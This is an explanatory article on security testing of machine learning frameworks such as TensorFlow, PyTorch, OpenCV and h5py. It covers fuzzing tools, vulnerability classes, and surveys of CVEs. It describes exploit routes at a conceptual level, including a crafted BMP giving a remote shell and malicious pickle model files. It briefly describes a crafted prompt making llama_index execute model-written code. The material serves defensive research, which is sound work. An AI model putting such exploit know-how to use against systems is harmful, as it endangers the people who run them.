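# Security testing of machine learning frameworks

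## What a machine learning framework is and how its security is tested

A machine learning framework is software that trains, stores, loads or runs models. PyTorch and TensorFlow do all four, while narrower programs such as vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama mostly load finished models and use them to answer requests. All of them work on tensors, which are multidimensional arrays with metadata such as shape, element type and the device that holds the data. They are big programs. Around January 2023, TensorFlow had about 2.26 million lines of C and C++ and 690,000 of Python, and PyTorch had 1.2 million of C and C++ and 780,000 of Python (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*).

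Security testing is a search for inputs that let an outsider do something the framework's user never allowed, such as running code on the machine, reading its files or stopping its service. Researchers examine source code or files without running them (static analysis), and they run the program on chosen inputs and watch what happens (dynamic analysis). The inputs worth testing depend on who can supply them, which changes over the life of a model.

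### One model from dataset to phone

To build a classifier that recognizes plants in photographs, for example, developers first gather pictures, many from the web, and the framework decodes each file into a tensor. Anyone who can get a picture into the collection therefore controls bytes that a native decoder will parse. TensorFlow's security guide lists PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV and a few other formats as safe to read from untrusted sources. For all other formats, including JPEG, it recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions.

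Training a large model takes many machines, which send one another tensors and commands. TensorFlow's server component and PyTorch's distributed package omit authorization and encryption for speed, as the TensorFlow guide and PyTorch's *Security Policy* state. Anyone who can reach the cluster's network can run code on it. That might be another tenant of the same data center or someone who has broken into an office laptop.

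The finished model is then saved as a file, which its makers may upload to a public hub such as Hugging Face. From then on, the untrusted party is whoever wrote the file or anyone able to replace it. Both projects warn that models are programs. A TensorFlow graph can contain operations powerful enough to amount to arbitrary code, and many PyTorch files use pickle, a format whose files can call functions as they load. Even stored values can do harm. If the surrounding code builds a file path from a string in a checkpoint (a saved state of the model), whoever wrote the checkpoint chooses the path. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) searched public records for Keras and PyTorch flaws that fitted its attack scenario and found eight. Seven, all in Keras, were triggered while the model was loading, and the eighth, in PyTorch, was triggered during inference,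 when the model runs on new data.

An inference server then holds the model in memory and answers requests over a network. Clients control the images or prompts, and often also lengths, shapes and the web addresses from which the server fetches pictures. Many of these servers are exposed to the open internet. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, found 63,243 live public services built on software for large language models (LLMs) and matched 45.6% of them to at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw.

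Last, a phone app ships with or downloads a compact copy of the model, which a small runtime executes. Whoever supplies the model file controls its graph. TensorFlow Lite, for example, once failed to check graphs for loops, so a crafted model could run forever or exhaust the stack, according to GCVE's *CVE-2021-29591* (2021).

### From a Python call to native code

Users of a framework mostly write Python, but the arithmetic runs in C++ and, on NVIDIA graphics processors, in CUDA. Some servers and deployment tools, such as Ollama, use Go. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 688 repositories of AI infrastructure. Python was the main language of 356, and TypeScript, Go, Rust and C++ were also widely used. Go checks array bounds as it runs, which removes most memory errors from pure Go code but does not prevent mistakes such as a wrong file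 path or an open port. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) gathered 295 LLM-related security advisories from GitHub. Go packages account for 22 of them, of which 14 are rated high or critical.

A single call shows how the layers meet. The PyTorch function `torch.logaddexp(x, y)` takes two tensors and computes log(eˣ + eʸ) for each pair of elements. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces it downward:

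1. An automatically generated C++ function checks that the arguments have the expected types and converts the Python objects into C++ ones.
2. A dispatcher picks an implementation according to the device, the element type and the memory layout.
3. If the model is training, a further layer records the operation so that PyTorch can compute gradients later.
4. A wrapper for the chosen device prepares the output tensor and calls the kernel, the loop that does the arithmetic. For ordinary numbers the kernel computes max(a, b) + log(1 + e^(−|a−b|)), which equals the original formula and avoids huge intermediate values.

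A typical call passes through more than 20 C++ functions. Problems arise when one layer relies on a check that no other layer makes. Step 1 checks that `x` is a tensor, but not that its shape suits the operator. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in EmbeddingBag, an operator that looks up and combines stored vectors. Its Python interface defines which combinations of dimension counts its two inputs may have. The C++ code did not enforce this, so a badly shaped tensor could reach code that assumed a valid shape.

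### The classes of flaw

Seven kinds of flaw recur in the cases that follow. The table lists each with its number in CWE, the public catalogue of software weakness types. The two arithmetic and memory examples come from *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, a 2023 survey by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, and the failed assertion comes from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package*.

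| Class | CWE | What goes wrong | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 502 | Stored bytes trigger function calls while a program rebuilds objects from them | LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning tool, handed a file location chosen by the user to PyTorch's loader | Dong and colleagues |
| Out-of-bounds access | 125, 787 | Code reads or writes outside an array's memory | A TensorFlow operator accepted an axis number below −1 and reached memory before the array | Shiri Harzevili and colleagues |
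| Integer overflow | 190 | A number outgrows its variable and wraps around | TensorFlow kept a tensor's element count in 32 bits | Shiri Harzevili and colleagues |
| Failed assertion | 617 | An internal check stops the whole process when it should reject one input | An input with a zero-sized dimension crashed a TensorFlow convolution model | GitLab |
| Path traversal | 22 | A file name leads outside the intended folder | A model archive places files outside the folder meant for it | Wang and colleagues |
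| Forged server-side request | 918 | A server fetches an address of the attacker's choice from inside its own network | Seven AI projects fetched addresses that an attacker could control | Dong and colleagues |
| Missing authentication | 306 | A service obeys anyone who can connect | TensorFlow's training server executes any graph it receives | TensorFlow |

A bug in one of these classes can cause a bug in another. For example, if a file declares a tensor of 65,536 by 65,536 elements, the element count is 2³², which a 32-bit variable stores as 0. If a program uses that number to allocate memory and then copies in the real data, the integer overflow causes an out-of-bounds write. A failed assertion matters more on a shared server, where one client's request cuts off everyone else, than on a researcher's laptop, where it only forces a restart.

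Attacks on a model's predictions are a separate subject. Adversarial images, jailbreak prompts and backdoors planted through training data exploit what the weights have learned, so they would work even on a framework with no bugs. A framework bug, such as an out-of-bounds write in an image decoder, can be exploited whatever the weights contain. Some attacks involve both the model and a bug in the surrounding code. The library llama_index passed code written by a language model to Python's `exec` function, so a crafted prompt could run commands on the server. The prompt manipulates the model, but the repairable flaw is in the ordinary code that executes the model's output unchecked. Flaws with a language model in the chain tend to be severe, and *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts 51.2% of them in the critical band.

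### Three grades of static analysis

The simplest static tools match patterns. Flawfinder and RATS search C and C++ text for the names of more than 200 risky functions, and Bandit does something similar for Python. These tools can run on any code without compiling it, but they don't take context into account. In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues ran Bandit on 278 projects that use machine learning (user code, not the frameworks themselves), removed false alarms by hand and kept 3,964 weaknesses. Two of their examples still look like false alarms. One is a "hard-coded password" that is really the standard placeholder for an unknown word, and the other is a line that picks random colors, which was filed under weak random numbers for cryptography.

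Taint analysis checks whether data from an attacker can reach a dangerous operation. The analyst specifies sources (such as a text field in a web page), sinks (such as `torch.load`, PyTorch's loading function) and the checks that make data safe, and the tool follows assignments and function calls from source to sink. In LLaMA-Factory, the location of an adapter, a small file of add-on weights, passes from the web form to the loader through ordinary function calls. In ms-swift, a tool with a similar purpose, the same value goes into a command line that the program launches as a new process. A tool that follows only direct function calls cannot track the value into that process, and Dong and colleagues found the ms-swift flaw by other means.

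Path-sensitive analysis follows each branch of the program separately and records the conditions that hold on it. It can therefore show that reading a tensor's third dimension is safe on a branch where the code has confirmed that the tensor has three dimensions, and unsafe on a branch where it has not. But the number of paths grows quickly with the number of branches. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches give about a billion paths, so practical tools such as Clang's static analyzer stop early or merge paths.

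*Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested five static analysis tools on 410 known flaws from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and mlpack. The tools found five of the flaws, or 1.2%. In an earlier test on 27 conventional projects, which the paper cites, detection rates were between 20% and 53%. Oddly, all the hits came from the two text matchers; Cppcheck, Infer and Clang's analyzer found nothing. At least one hit looks like luck. Flawfinder flagged a TensorFlow line because it contains a text-joining function whose name is on its list, but the actual flaw was that the line set too small a stack for a thread.

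The test gave the tools only the files that a fix had changed, which probably hurt those that follow data across a program. Still, the missed cases show a real gap. One TensorFlow function reads the third dimension of a shape. According to a comment, it assumes the shape has at least three dimensions, but nothing enforces this. A general-purpose analyzer has no rule requiring a dimension check before this read.

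Static analysis can inspect code for hardware the tester does not own and detect missing checks, but using it to prove that an outsider can reach the suspicious line is difficult. Language models are now used for part of this inspection. Dong and colleagues gave software agents a published flaw and had them search other projects for similar ones; 24 of the 31 candidates in their benchmark were real. By March 2026, the agents described in *TitanCA* (2026) had found 203 vulnerabilities in open-source software in general that developers then confirmed and fixed.

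### The parts of dynamic analysis

Most dynamic testing of frameworks is fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. Randomly altered bytes work well for testing a file parser, but an operator's first type check rejects nearly all of them. A generator for operators therefore has to use the rules for which combinations of shapes and settings are legal, and produce inputs near the limits of those rules.

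Coverage feedback guides how a fuzzer generates inputs. The tester compiles the program with counters that record which branches ran, and the fuzzer keeps any input that reached a new branch and makes further variations of it. Without this feedback, a fuzzer can spend days testing the same shallow error-handling code.

A sanitizer is a set of checks compiled into the program. AddressSanitizer, the best known, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and reports any access to them. Without a sanitizer, a program that slightly overruns a block often reads a few stray bytes, returns a slightly wrong number and keeps running. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle by exploring operator settings, and most were silent memory errors of this kind, which a tester looking only for crashes would have missed.

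A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a result is wrong. Yang and colleagues list four kinds in use. A crash oracle detects when the process crashes. A differential oracle compares two implementations, such as the CPU and GPU versions of one operator. A numerical oracle looks for results that are impossible or wildly inaccurate. A metamorphic oracle checks a relation that must hold between runs; for example, `logaddexp(x, y)` must equal `logaddexp(y, x)`, whatever the correct value is. The choice of oracle determines which bugs a fuzzer can find. PyTorch's compiler once merged several steps on the assumption that a certain value was positive when it could be zero. The only symptom was wrong output, which the fuzzer in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) caught as a numerical inconsistency. The bug still received a vulnerability number.

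Crash triage comes last and still takes a lot of human time. The tester groups crashes that share a cause, shrinks each input to the smallest one that still fails, and works out whether an outsider could supply it. That final check often decides whether a crash counts as a security issue. The TensorFlow project accepts memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if an attacker can reach it through a benign, production-grade model, so a crash that needs the victim's own Python script to pass absurd arguments does not qualify.

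Dynamic analysis gives concrete evidence of a fault because it produces an input that makes the program fail. It covers only the code that ran, on the hardware used for the test. It also does poorly at finding missing authentication, because a server that responds to an unauthenticated request does not crash or trigger a sanitizer error.

### Vulnerability numbers and severity scores

A CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability in particular software, while a CWE number identifies a kind of weakness. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details to CVE records, including severity scores, which usually follow the 0-to-10 CVSS scale. HiddenLayer's *Deserialization of untrusted data leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory on TensorFlow Probability, gives a score of 7.8, which counts as high. The string of letters beside the score shows the basis for it: the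 attack is local and uncomplicated, needs no account, needs a user to do something (in practice, open a file), and can fully compromise secrecy, integrity and availability. The score measures how bad an attack would be and is little guide to how likely one is.

A flaw can have a CVE number even if the maintainers don't consider it a vulnerability. Tenable's *CVE 2024 48063* describes code execution through PyTorch's distributed features and notes that several parties dispute the entry because the behavior is intended. A similar record, CVE-2024-5480, was rejected. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan* suggests that it was rejected because of the project's policy of trusted networks. Wang and colleagues still count CVE-2024-5480 among their vulnerabilities.

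The number of vulnerabilities reported in a framework reflects reporting habits as well as code. Lai and colleagues report that TensorFlow's total rose from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. They add that TensorFlow was the only one of their five frameworks to maintain its own list of security advisories. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) attributes a 2021 peak in vulnerabilities across the packages that LLM projects depend on largely to a few packages such as TensorFlow.

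### What the surveys have counted

For a 2023 survey, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues searched the change histories of TensorFlow, PyTorch, NumPy, SciPy, pandas, scikit-learn and mlpack up to September 2021. They checked 5,609 candidate changes by hand and kept 683 that fixed a vulnerability, only 36 of which had CVE numbers. Memory errors such as leaks and null pointers made up 33% of the vulnerabilities, numeric errors 28.9%, and buffer errors, which include out-of-bounds access, 14%. About 46% caused a crash or a segmentation fault, which a fuzzer can detect without extra checks. Most of the others exhausted resources or produced unexpected results.

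The paper names missing checks on tensor and array properties as the most frequent root cause, but its tables attribute 73 flaws to missing checks and 112 to poor memory management, about half of the latter in NumPy. The claim holds for TensorFlow and PyTorch alone, with 56 flaws from missing checks and 4 from poor memory management. It is also consistent with the most common fix, which was adding such a check.

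Later studies have looked at more recent flaws, though in different software.

| Study | Material | Flaws | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiri Harzevili and colleagues | Fixes in seven libraries, to September 2021 | 683 | Memory and numeric errors |
| Lai and colleagues | Five deep learning frameworks, to January 2023 | 3,049 | (2,154 of them in TensorFlow) |
| Wang and colleagues | 77 LLM projects, from late 2022 | 529 | Path traversal (22.9%), injection (17.2%), access control (14.4%) |
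| Dong and colleagues | 18 AI infrastructure projects, from January 2024 | 251 | Across projects: resource exhaustion, access-control bypass, forged requests, unsafe model loading |
| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub advisories that mention LLMs, January 2025 to January 2026 | 295 | Code injection (24), command injection and unsafe deserialization (22 each) |

Memory errors make up much of the 2023 survey but are absent from the ten most frequent weaknesses in the 2026 advisories. This is more likely because the later studies count different things than because memory errors have gone away. The later studies cover chat interfaces, agent tools and model servers, most of them written in Python or TypeScript, and they count publicly reported flaws instead of quiet fixes. The breakdown by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. In their data, the 67 flaws in training frameworks were still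 mainly memory corruption and mismanaged resources, while the flaws in front ends came from exposure to user input. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to LLM systems. None of the four later studies repeats the 2023 count on the same seven libraries, so it is unclear how far the mix of weaknesses in TensorFlow and PyTorch has changed since 2021.

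## Data readers in Caffe, TensorFlow, Torch and h5py

A data reader turns stored images, sound or tables into tensors. When researchers began to treat machine learning software as an attack surface, they looked at data readers first, because that is where outside data enters the program. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017), which seems to be the first such study, tested OpenCV, a computer vision library, and Malheur, a program that groups malware samples by their behavior. The bugs it reported are no longer current.

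Fuzzers ordinarily report crashes, but the team also wanted to find inputs that silently produced a wrong answer, so they changed what counted as a crash. They added a handler around OpenCV's image parser that made real crashes look like normal exits, and a line after the face detector that deliberately crashed the program whenever the detector found no face. Starting from a portrait, the fuzzer tried 10.1 million variations before producing a JPEG that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV rendered incorrectly, causing the detector to miss the face. Unlike an ordinary adversarial image, this JPEG exploited a bug in the image reader.

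The study found three bugs in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in scikit-learn and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack its input. The libarchive bug let an attacker run code with a crafted archive. One of the Malheur bugs let a single file overwrite the stored features of samples that other people had supplied, though the demonstration worked only with address randomization, a standard defense, switched off. The team found the scikit-learn bug, a loss of precision with very large numbers, by reading the source code, because they had no fuzzing tool for Python.

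Stevens and colleagues also proposed a simple defense of opening every image with the Python Imaging Library first and discarding any it rejects. It rejected all but 7 of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, but accepted the misrendered portraits because they were valid JPEGs. The filter also passes untrusted bytes through another native parser. The *Security* page for Pillow, the present-day successor to the Python Imaging Library, lists the parsing of untrusted images as the library's main attack surface.

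### What the frameworks depended on in 2017

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines the deep learning frameworks themselves. It is also dated, since it covers TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7, the Lua-based predecessor of PyTorch.

| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | CVEs found, by library |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 887,000 | 97 Python modules | NumPy 1, wave.py 1 |
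| Caffe | 127,000 | 137 system libraries | OpenCV 11, libjasper 1, OpenEXR 1 |
| Torch | 590,000 | 48 Lua modules | OpenCV 11 (the same ones) |

The dependency counts use different units, so they are not comparable across frameworks. All 15 CVEs the study lists are in third-party libraries or modules, not in the frameworks' own code. Image and sound formats are old and full of optional features, so framework developers use existing fast C libraries to decode them. Caffe called OpenCV and libjasper directly, so a developer who loaded an image with one line of code relied on parsers they might not have known about.

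The search method probably exaggerates this pattern. Xiao and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, which suits parsers because a parser takes a different branch for almost every field in a file. They point out that nearly all images follow the same path through a handwriting classifier, so coverage feedback does little to reveal errors in the model's arithmetic; fuzzing operators requires other techniques.

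### From a malformed bitmap to a remote shell

An attacker can use one of the OpenCV flaws to take over a machine with a malicious BMP image. A BMP file may contain a palette, a table of colors that the pixels refer to by number. OpenCV's reader reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colors of four bytes each. It then copied as many colors as the file's header specified, without checking whether that number exceeded 256. If it did, the reader wrote past the end of the table into neighboring memory.

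Xiao and colleagues used this overflow to write to memory addresses of their choice. They then attacked Caffe's sample image classifier, which loads images through OpenCV, and obtained a remote shell (a command line on the victim's machine) using only a crafted picture.

A taint analysis could catch this bug by following the color count from the file to the length of the copy, and a fuzzer could catch it by triggering the overflow under AddressSanitizer. OpenCV's developers confirmed the study's findings and patched many of them. For a related flaw, in which the BMP reader wrote pixels outside the image's memory, they added a check to the common loading function. The check requires a positive width and height, and it limits both dimensions and the total number of pixels. Every format goes through that function, so the check also protects the readers for other formats.

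The study distinguishes three harms, of which a compromised machine is the worst. The most common is a crash or a hang, and the study lists 12 of the 15 CVEs as crashes or denial of service. For example, NumPy's array-padding function looped forever when given an empty array, and a sample program for classifying city sounds hung on a crafted sound file.

The remaining harm is a wrong classification. An attacker who can write to memory might overwrite the model's answer or make the program skip part of the model. The study argues that its memory bugs make this possible but does not demonstrate it. The misrendered portrait from *Summoning Demons* is better evidence, and it needed no memory corruption. Xiao and colleagues noticed a similar problem in training data, where frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes decode the same file differently. Someone checking a dataset by eye could see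 a harmless picture while the framework trained on something else.

### The Sydr-Fuzz pipeline

Google's Atheris is a Python fuzzing tool that mutates inputs and tracks coverage in both Python and native code. *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks* (Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues, 2024) describes Sydr-Fuzz, a pipeline that uses Atheris as its engine. The pipeline fuzzes a program, trims the set of inputs, sorts the crashes and measures coverage.

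The team chose its fuzzing targets by mapping the attack surface. They divided each framework into a core, mostly C and C++, and an ecosystem of extensions and libraries built on it, and they counted the core's third-party modules as part of the surface. Then they looked for Python functions that pass outside data to native code. They picked `torch.jit.load`, which loads a saved model, in PyTorch 1.13 and the constructor that opens a file in h5py 3.8.0. h5py is the Python interface to HDF5, a format for large arrays that Keras also uses for saved models. In TensorFlow 2.11 they wrote targets for the input, audio, image, string and Keras modules. The PyTorch and h5py targets are short programs that save the fuzzer's bytes to a file and call the chosen function on it.

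Atheris gets no feedback from native code unless the tester compiles that code with coverage counters, so the team rebuilt each project from source with these counters and AddressSanitizer. For h5py, the team built the HDF5 C library first and then h5py on top of it. A run counted as a failure if Python raised an uncaught exception or the sanitizer stopped the program. Each target had at most four processor cores, and fuzzing ended after an hour without new coverage or after 24 hours in total.

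Corpus minimization comes both before and after fuzzing. The corpus is the set of inputs that the fuzzer starts from and adds to. Many of these inputs exercise the same code, and discarding the redundant ones lets the fuzzer start faster and shortens the later steps.

The Casr toolset triages crashes by rerunning each crashing input and recording the error, the line where it happened, the stack trace (the chain of function calls that led there) and a rough severity grade. It then removes calls that belong to the fuzzer, the sanitizer or standard libraries, and treats crashes with the same remaining trace as one. Finally, it groups similar traces. The distance between two traces is 1 minus their similarity, and the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a trace in one and a trace in the other, so one very different trace is enough to keep two groups apart. Casr reduced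 345 PyTorch crashes to 2 and 190 h5py crashes to 1. Rerunning the PyTorch crashes took about an hour because Atheris starts slowly, while the comparison took seconds.

Coverage measurement shows which code the corpus has reached. Sydr-Fuzz uses coverage.py, a standard tool that records which Python lines ran. For a library like h5py, it misses the parsing, which happens in C.

### Three new bugs

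| Target | Crashing inputs | Distinct bugs | Location and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `torch.jit.load` | 345 | 2 | FlatBuffers, a third-party serialization library: a null pointer and an invalid read |
| h5py, file constructor | 190 | 1 | HDF5 C library: an out-of-bounds read |
| TensorFlow, five modules | 0 | 0 | |

The team submitted fixes for all three bugs, each of which was in a C or C++ library underneath the Python package, much as in 2017. Yegorov and colleagues also reproduced both PyTorch crashes through the C++ interface, and fuzzing the HDF5 library directly found the h5py crash too. The experiment therefore shows that Python targets can reach native bugs, but not that they reach bugs that C++ targets miss. The group's earlier C++ targets had found more bugs, including an endless loop in TensorFlow's WAV decoder and many errors in PyTorch and its image library, torchvision.

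The zero for TensorFlow could mean that the decoders are solid or that the fuzzer never got far into them, and the paper gives no coverage percentages that would help decide. Much longer fuzzing campaigns have missed many bugs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework, after seven years of automated fuzzing. Only two fuzz targets were active, and they covered about 19% of the code. Even high coverage would not rule out bugs. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without hitting the one value that makes it divide by zero.

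There is also some direct evidence that hand-written Python targets miss bugs. *SnakeCharmer* (Sherman and Nagy, 2026) generated targets automatically for 21 Python libraries, using static analysis of the Python and native code to infer which arguments each function accepts. These targets covered 1.87 times as much code as the expert-written ones in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and found 20 new bugs. Part of the difficulty is the test oracle, because the same type of Python exception can be a bug in one library and the proper response to bad input in another. Time also matters. Shirai, Nourry and Kashiwa (2026) found that bugs in OSS-Fuzz's Python projects took longer to detect. A 24-hour limit is short compared with continuous fuzzing, so three bugs are best read as a minimum.

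### Data readers in 2025 and 2026

Flaws of this kind still turn up in the same libraries. In July 2025 OpenCV's developers disclosed one in how OpenCV reads JPEG 2000 images, which it decodes with the OpenJPEG library. GitHub Security Lab explains that OpenCV passed OpenJPEG an uninitialized pointer, expecting OpenJPEG to set it. If the image header was invalid, OpenJPEG didn't set the pointer. OpenJPEG then failed to check whether it had read the header successfully, and wrote to whatever address the pointer contained. A crafted image could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code.

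Either project could have prevented the bug, OpenCV by setting the pointer to null and OpenJPEG by checking the result, so there are two records. OSV's *CVE-2025-53644* (2025) covers OpenCV 4.10.0 and 4.11.0, fixed in 4.12.0, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-54874* (2025) covers OpenJPEG 2.5.1 through 2.5.3. A fuzzer can easily miss this kind of flaw because the outcome depends on what earlier calls left in memory. Static analysis can find it, but only if the tool accounts for the possibility that a function in another library may return without setting the pointer.

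*Summoning Demons* raised the question of who should fix bugs in a dependency. TensorFlow's present policy partly answers it, since the project does not treat flaws in parsing formats outside its safe list as TensorFlow vulnerabilities. Checking file names is not enough to restrict a program to safe formats, because Pillow chooses among its more than 40 parsers by a file's first bytes. A file called `photo.png` can therefore end up in the JPEG 2000 parser. Pillow's maintainers put sandboxing first among their recommendations, which also include an explicit list of accepted formats.

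The consequences are more serious when a server accepts media from strangers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a memory overflow in another JPEG 2000 decoder, part of the video-decoding code that the inference server vLLM uses. Combined with a second flaw that revealed memory addresses, it allowed remote code execution on servers running a video model. The advisory rates the severity of the combination 9.8 out of 10.

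HDF5 has also continued to need repairs. Version 2.2.0, from July 2026, fixes a heap overflow that a malicious file could trigger and adds checks on another kind of metadata (HDF Group, *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 and Two August Events (Newsletter #210)*, 2026). In an audit published a month later, Heber and Pourmal (2026) attribute these problems to HDF5's design. Metadata in an HDF5 file can influence how much memory a program allocates, which outside resources it opens and which plugins it loads, according to *Released*, the HDF Group's announcement of the audit. Heber and Pourmal argue that patches alone will not eliminate these classes of flaw. They propose splitting the parser into one stage that decodes the file and another that builds objects from the result. They also want shared arithmetic routines that catch overflows, fuzzing that follows the format's structure, and security profiles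 for opening files that may be hostile.

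## Fuzzing the operators of TensorFlow and PyTorch

A framework's operators compute on the tensors that its data readers produce. A reader often takes its input straight from an untrusted file, but an operator's arguments usually come from the developer's own Python code, so researchers and maintainers disagree about which operator crashes are security flaws. Several teams have each found dozens of crashes by fuzzing TensorFlow and PyTorch. A missing check was the most common cause.

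### Why random bytes fail

An operator call is valid only if the types, shapes and values of its arguments are compatible. TensorFlow's `BatchMatMulV3`, for example, multiplies two stacks of matrices, `x` and `y`. Both must have a suitable element type, and the last dimension of `x` must equal the second-to-last dimension of `y`. Deng, Meng and colleagues point out in *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (2023) that TensorFlow's documentation omits the dimension rule. A fuzzer that draws both sizes at random from 1 to 100 satisfies this rule once in a hundred tries on average. The operator rejects the others at its first checks, before the kernel runs.

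The most useful inputs are legal but unusual, and a tensor with a zero-sized dimension is the standard example. A tensor of shape (3, 0) has three rows with nothing in them. It is valid, and ordinary programs produce such tensors, for instance when a filter removes every item from a list. Imagine an operator that returns the largest value in each row:

1. It checks that the tensor holds numbers, which is true of its type.
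2. It checks that the tensor has two dimensions, which it does.
3. The kernel takes the first element of each row as the largest so far and compares the others with it. There is no first element, so the kernel reads whatever lies in memory at that address.

An operator that divided by the row length would instead stop with an arithmetic error. In both cases, the fix is to add a check before the kernel starts.

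GitLab lists a TensorFlow model that crashes on a zero-sized dimension. The model had a single Convolution3DTranspose layer and worked properly on expected inputs.

### AIModel-Mutator and the model graph

*AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fuzzes TensorFlow through saved models. Randomly changed model files rarely pass the format check, so the tool loads a file as a graph of operators and changes the graph. It still can't change a single node arbitrarily, because each operator depends on data from other operators.

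The tool uses a set of rules to keep the graph valid:

- It takes operator names from TensorFlow's registry, which also specifies the element types each operator accepts. It is free to change shapes and values.
- It keeps every input slot in the graph compatible with the tensor that will fill it.
- It respects rules that link several tensors. A sparse tensor, for example, stores only some of its values, along with their positions, and each position needs as many coordinates as the tensor has dimensions.

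Within these limits, the tool favors inputs likely to cause trouble. Zero is a good choice for the size of a dimension, since the range of possible sizes is too large to search. For the number of dimensions, the team recommends 0, 1, 2 and 4, because most operators check this number and reject large values.

The team tested the tool on TensorFlow 2.4.3. It generated models that reproduced 66 known CVEs, and it found 6 new vulnerabilities, which TensorFlow's developers confirmed. The presentation gives no running time and no comparison with another fuzzer. Reproducing known flaws is easier than finding new ones, because known flaws can suggest which rules to write, so the 6 new vulnerabilities are the better measure of how well the tool discovers bugs. The 66 reproduced CVEs show that a model file can also trigger many operator bugs that look like mistakes in a Python script.

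### IvySyn and the native kernels

*IvySyn*, by Christou, Jin and colleagues, starts fuzzing in the native code instead of the Python API. C++ functions must declare the types of their arguments, which Python functions generally don't, so a fuzzer in the C++ layer can identify which argument is a tensor and which is an integer without manual annotations.

IvySyn works in five steps:

1. It locates the kernels by the frameworks' own conventions. TensorFlow's kernels inherit from a common C++ class, and PyTorch lists its native functions in one file. IvySyn wraps each kernel in fuzzing code.
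2. It runs the unit tests that the framework's developers wrote. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the wrapper calls the kernel over and over with altered arguments. Because a real test led there, the rest of the program is in a proper state.
3. It draws the altered arguments from a pool for each type. The pools contain tensors with extreme values, zero-sized dimensions or as many as 15 dimensions, along with empty lists, zeros and very long strings.
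4. When a kernel crashes, IvySyn records the arguments and restarts the test.
5. It translates those arguments into Python and looks up which Python function leads to the kernel. It then writes a short program that repeats the crash.

IvySyn's last step checks whether anyone can cause a kernel crash from outside the C++ code. IvySyn fuzzed 1,159 kernels and crashed 184 of them. It produced working Python programs for 135 of the crashes, in less than three seconds altogether. In PyTorch it failed on 32 crashes, and for 31 of these no Python function led to the kernel.

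Christou and colleagues compared IvySyn with Atheris, the coverage-guided engine of Sydr-Fuzz, on 308 TensorFlow and 283 PyTorch kernels. They fuzzed each kernel for up to 20 minutes. Atheris normally needs a hand-written target for each function, but the team instead generated the targets with IvySyn, in one version with type information and one without. The table shows the median number of crashes over five runs.

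| Fuzzer | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| IvySyn | 71 | 23 |
| Atheris with argument types | 59 | 17 |
| Atheris without argument types | 35 | 8 |

IvySyn uses no coverage feedback, yet it finished the TensorFlow kernels in about 9 hours, while Atheris with types took about 85. Knowing the types clearly helped, since it raised Atheris's TensorFlow result from 35 to 59. The rest of IvySyn's lead is harder to interpret because Christou and colleagues designed its argument pools after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs, as well as PyTorch bug reports. The tool therefore started with good information about where these two frameworks tend to break, a possible bias that they acknowledge.

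IvySyn leaves some inputs untested because it fills each tensor with one repeated value and doesn't alter certain fixed settings of TensorFlow operators. DocTer, an earlier fuzzer, learns argument rules from documentation with the help of human annotations. In a comparison on 230 kernels, it found 11 crashing calls that IvySyn missed and missed 19 that IvySyn found.

The developers of the two frameworks fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities that IvySyn had found, and 39 received CVE numbers. One was in TensorFlow's `EditDistance`, which measures how different two sequences are. The kernel computed a position in its output array from the caller's arguments and checked that the position was not past the end. It did not check whether the position was negative, so it could write to memory before the array. The fix added a check for negative positions. Another flaw was in a PyTorch function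 that inserted a number into a list at a position chosen by the caller. The function checked neither the number nor the position.

Both are serious, but most of the 135 crashes are milder. The team used AddressSanitizer to sort the segmentation faults by cause.

| What the Python program triggers | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Failed internal check | 56 | 0 |
| Arithmetic exception, such as division by zero | 4 | 16 |
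| Null pointer | 18 | 10 |
| Invalid read at a controlled or heap address | 6 | 16 |
| Invalid write at a controlled address or on the heap | 2 | 3 |
| Fault in a GPU kernel, which AddressSanitizer could not analyze | 0 | 4 |

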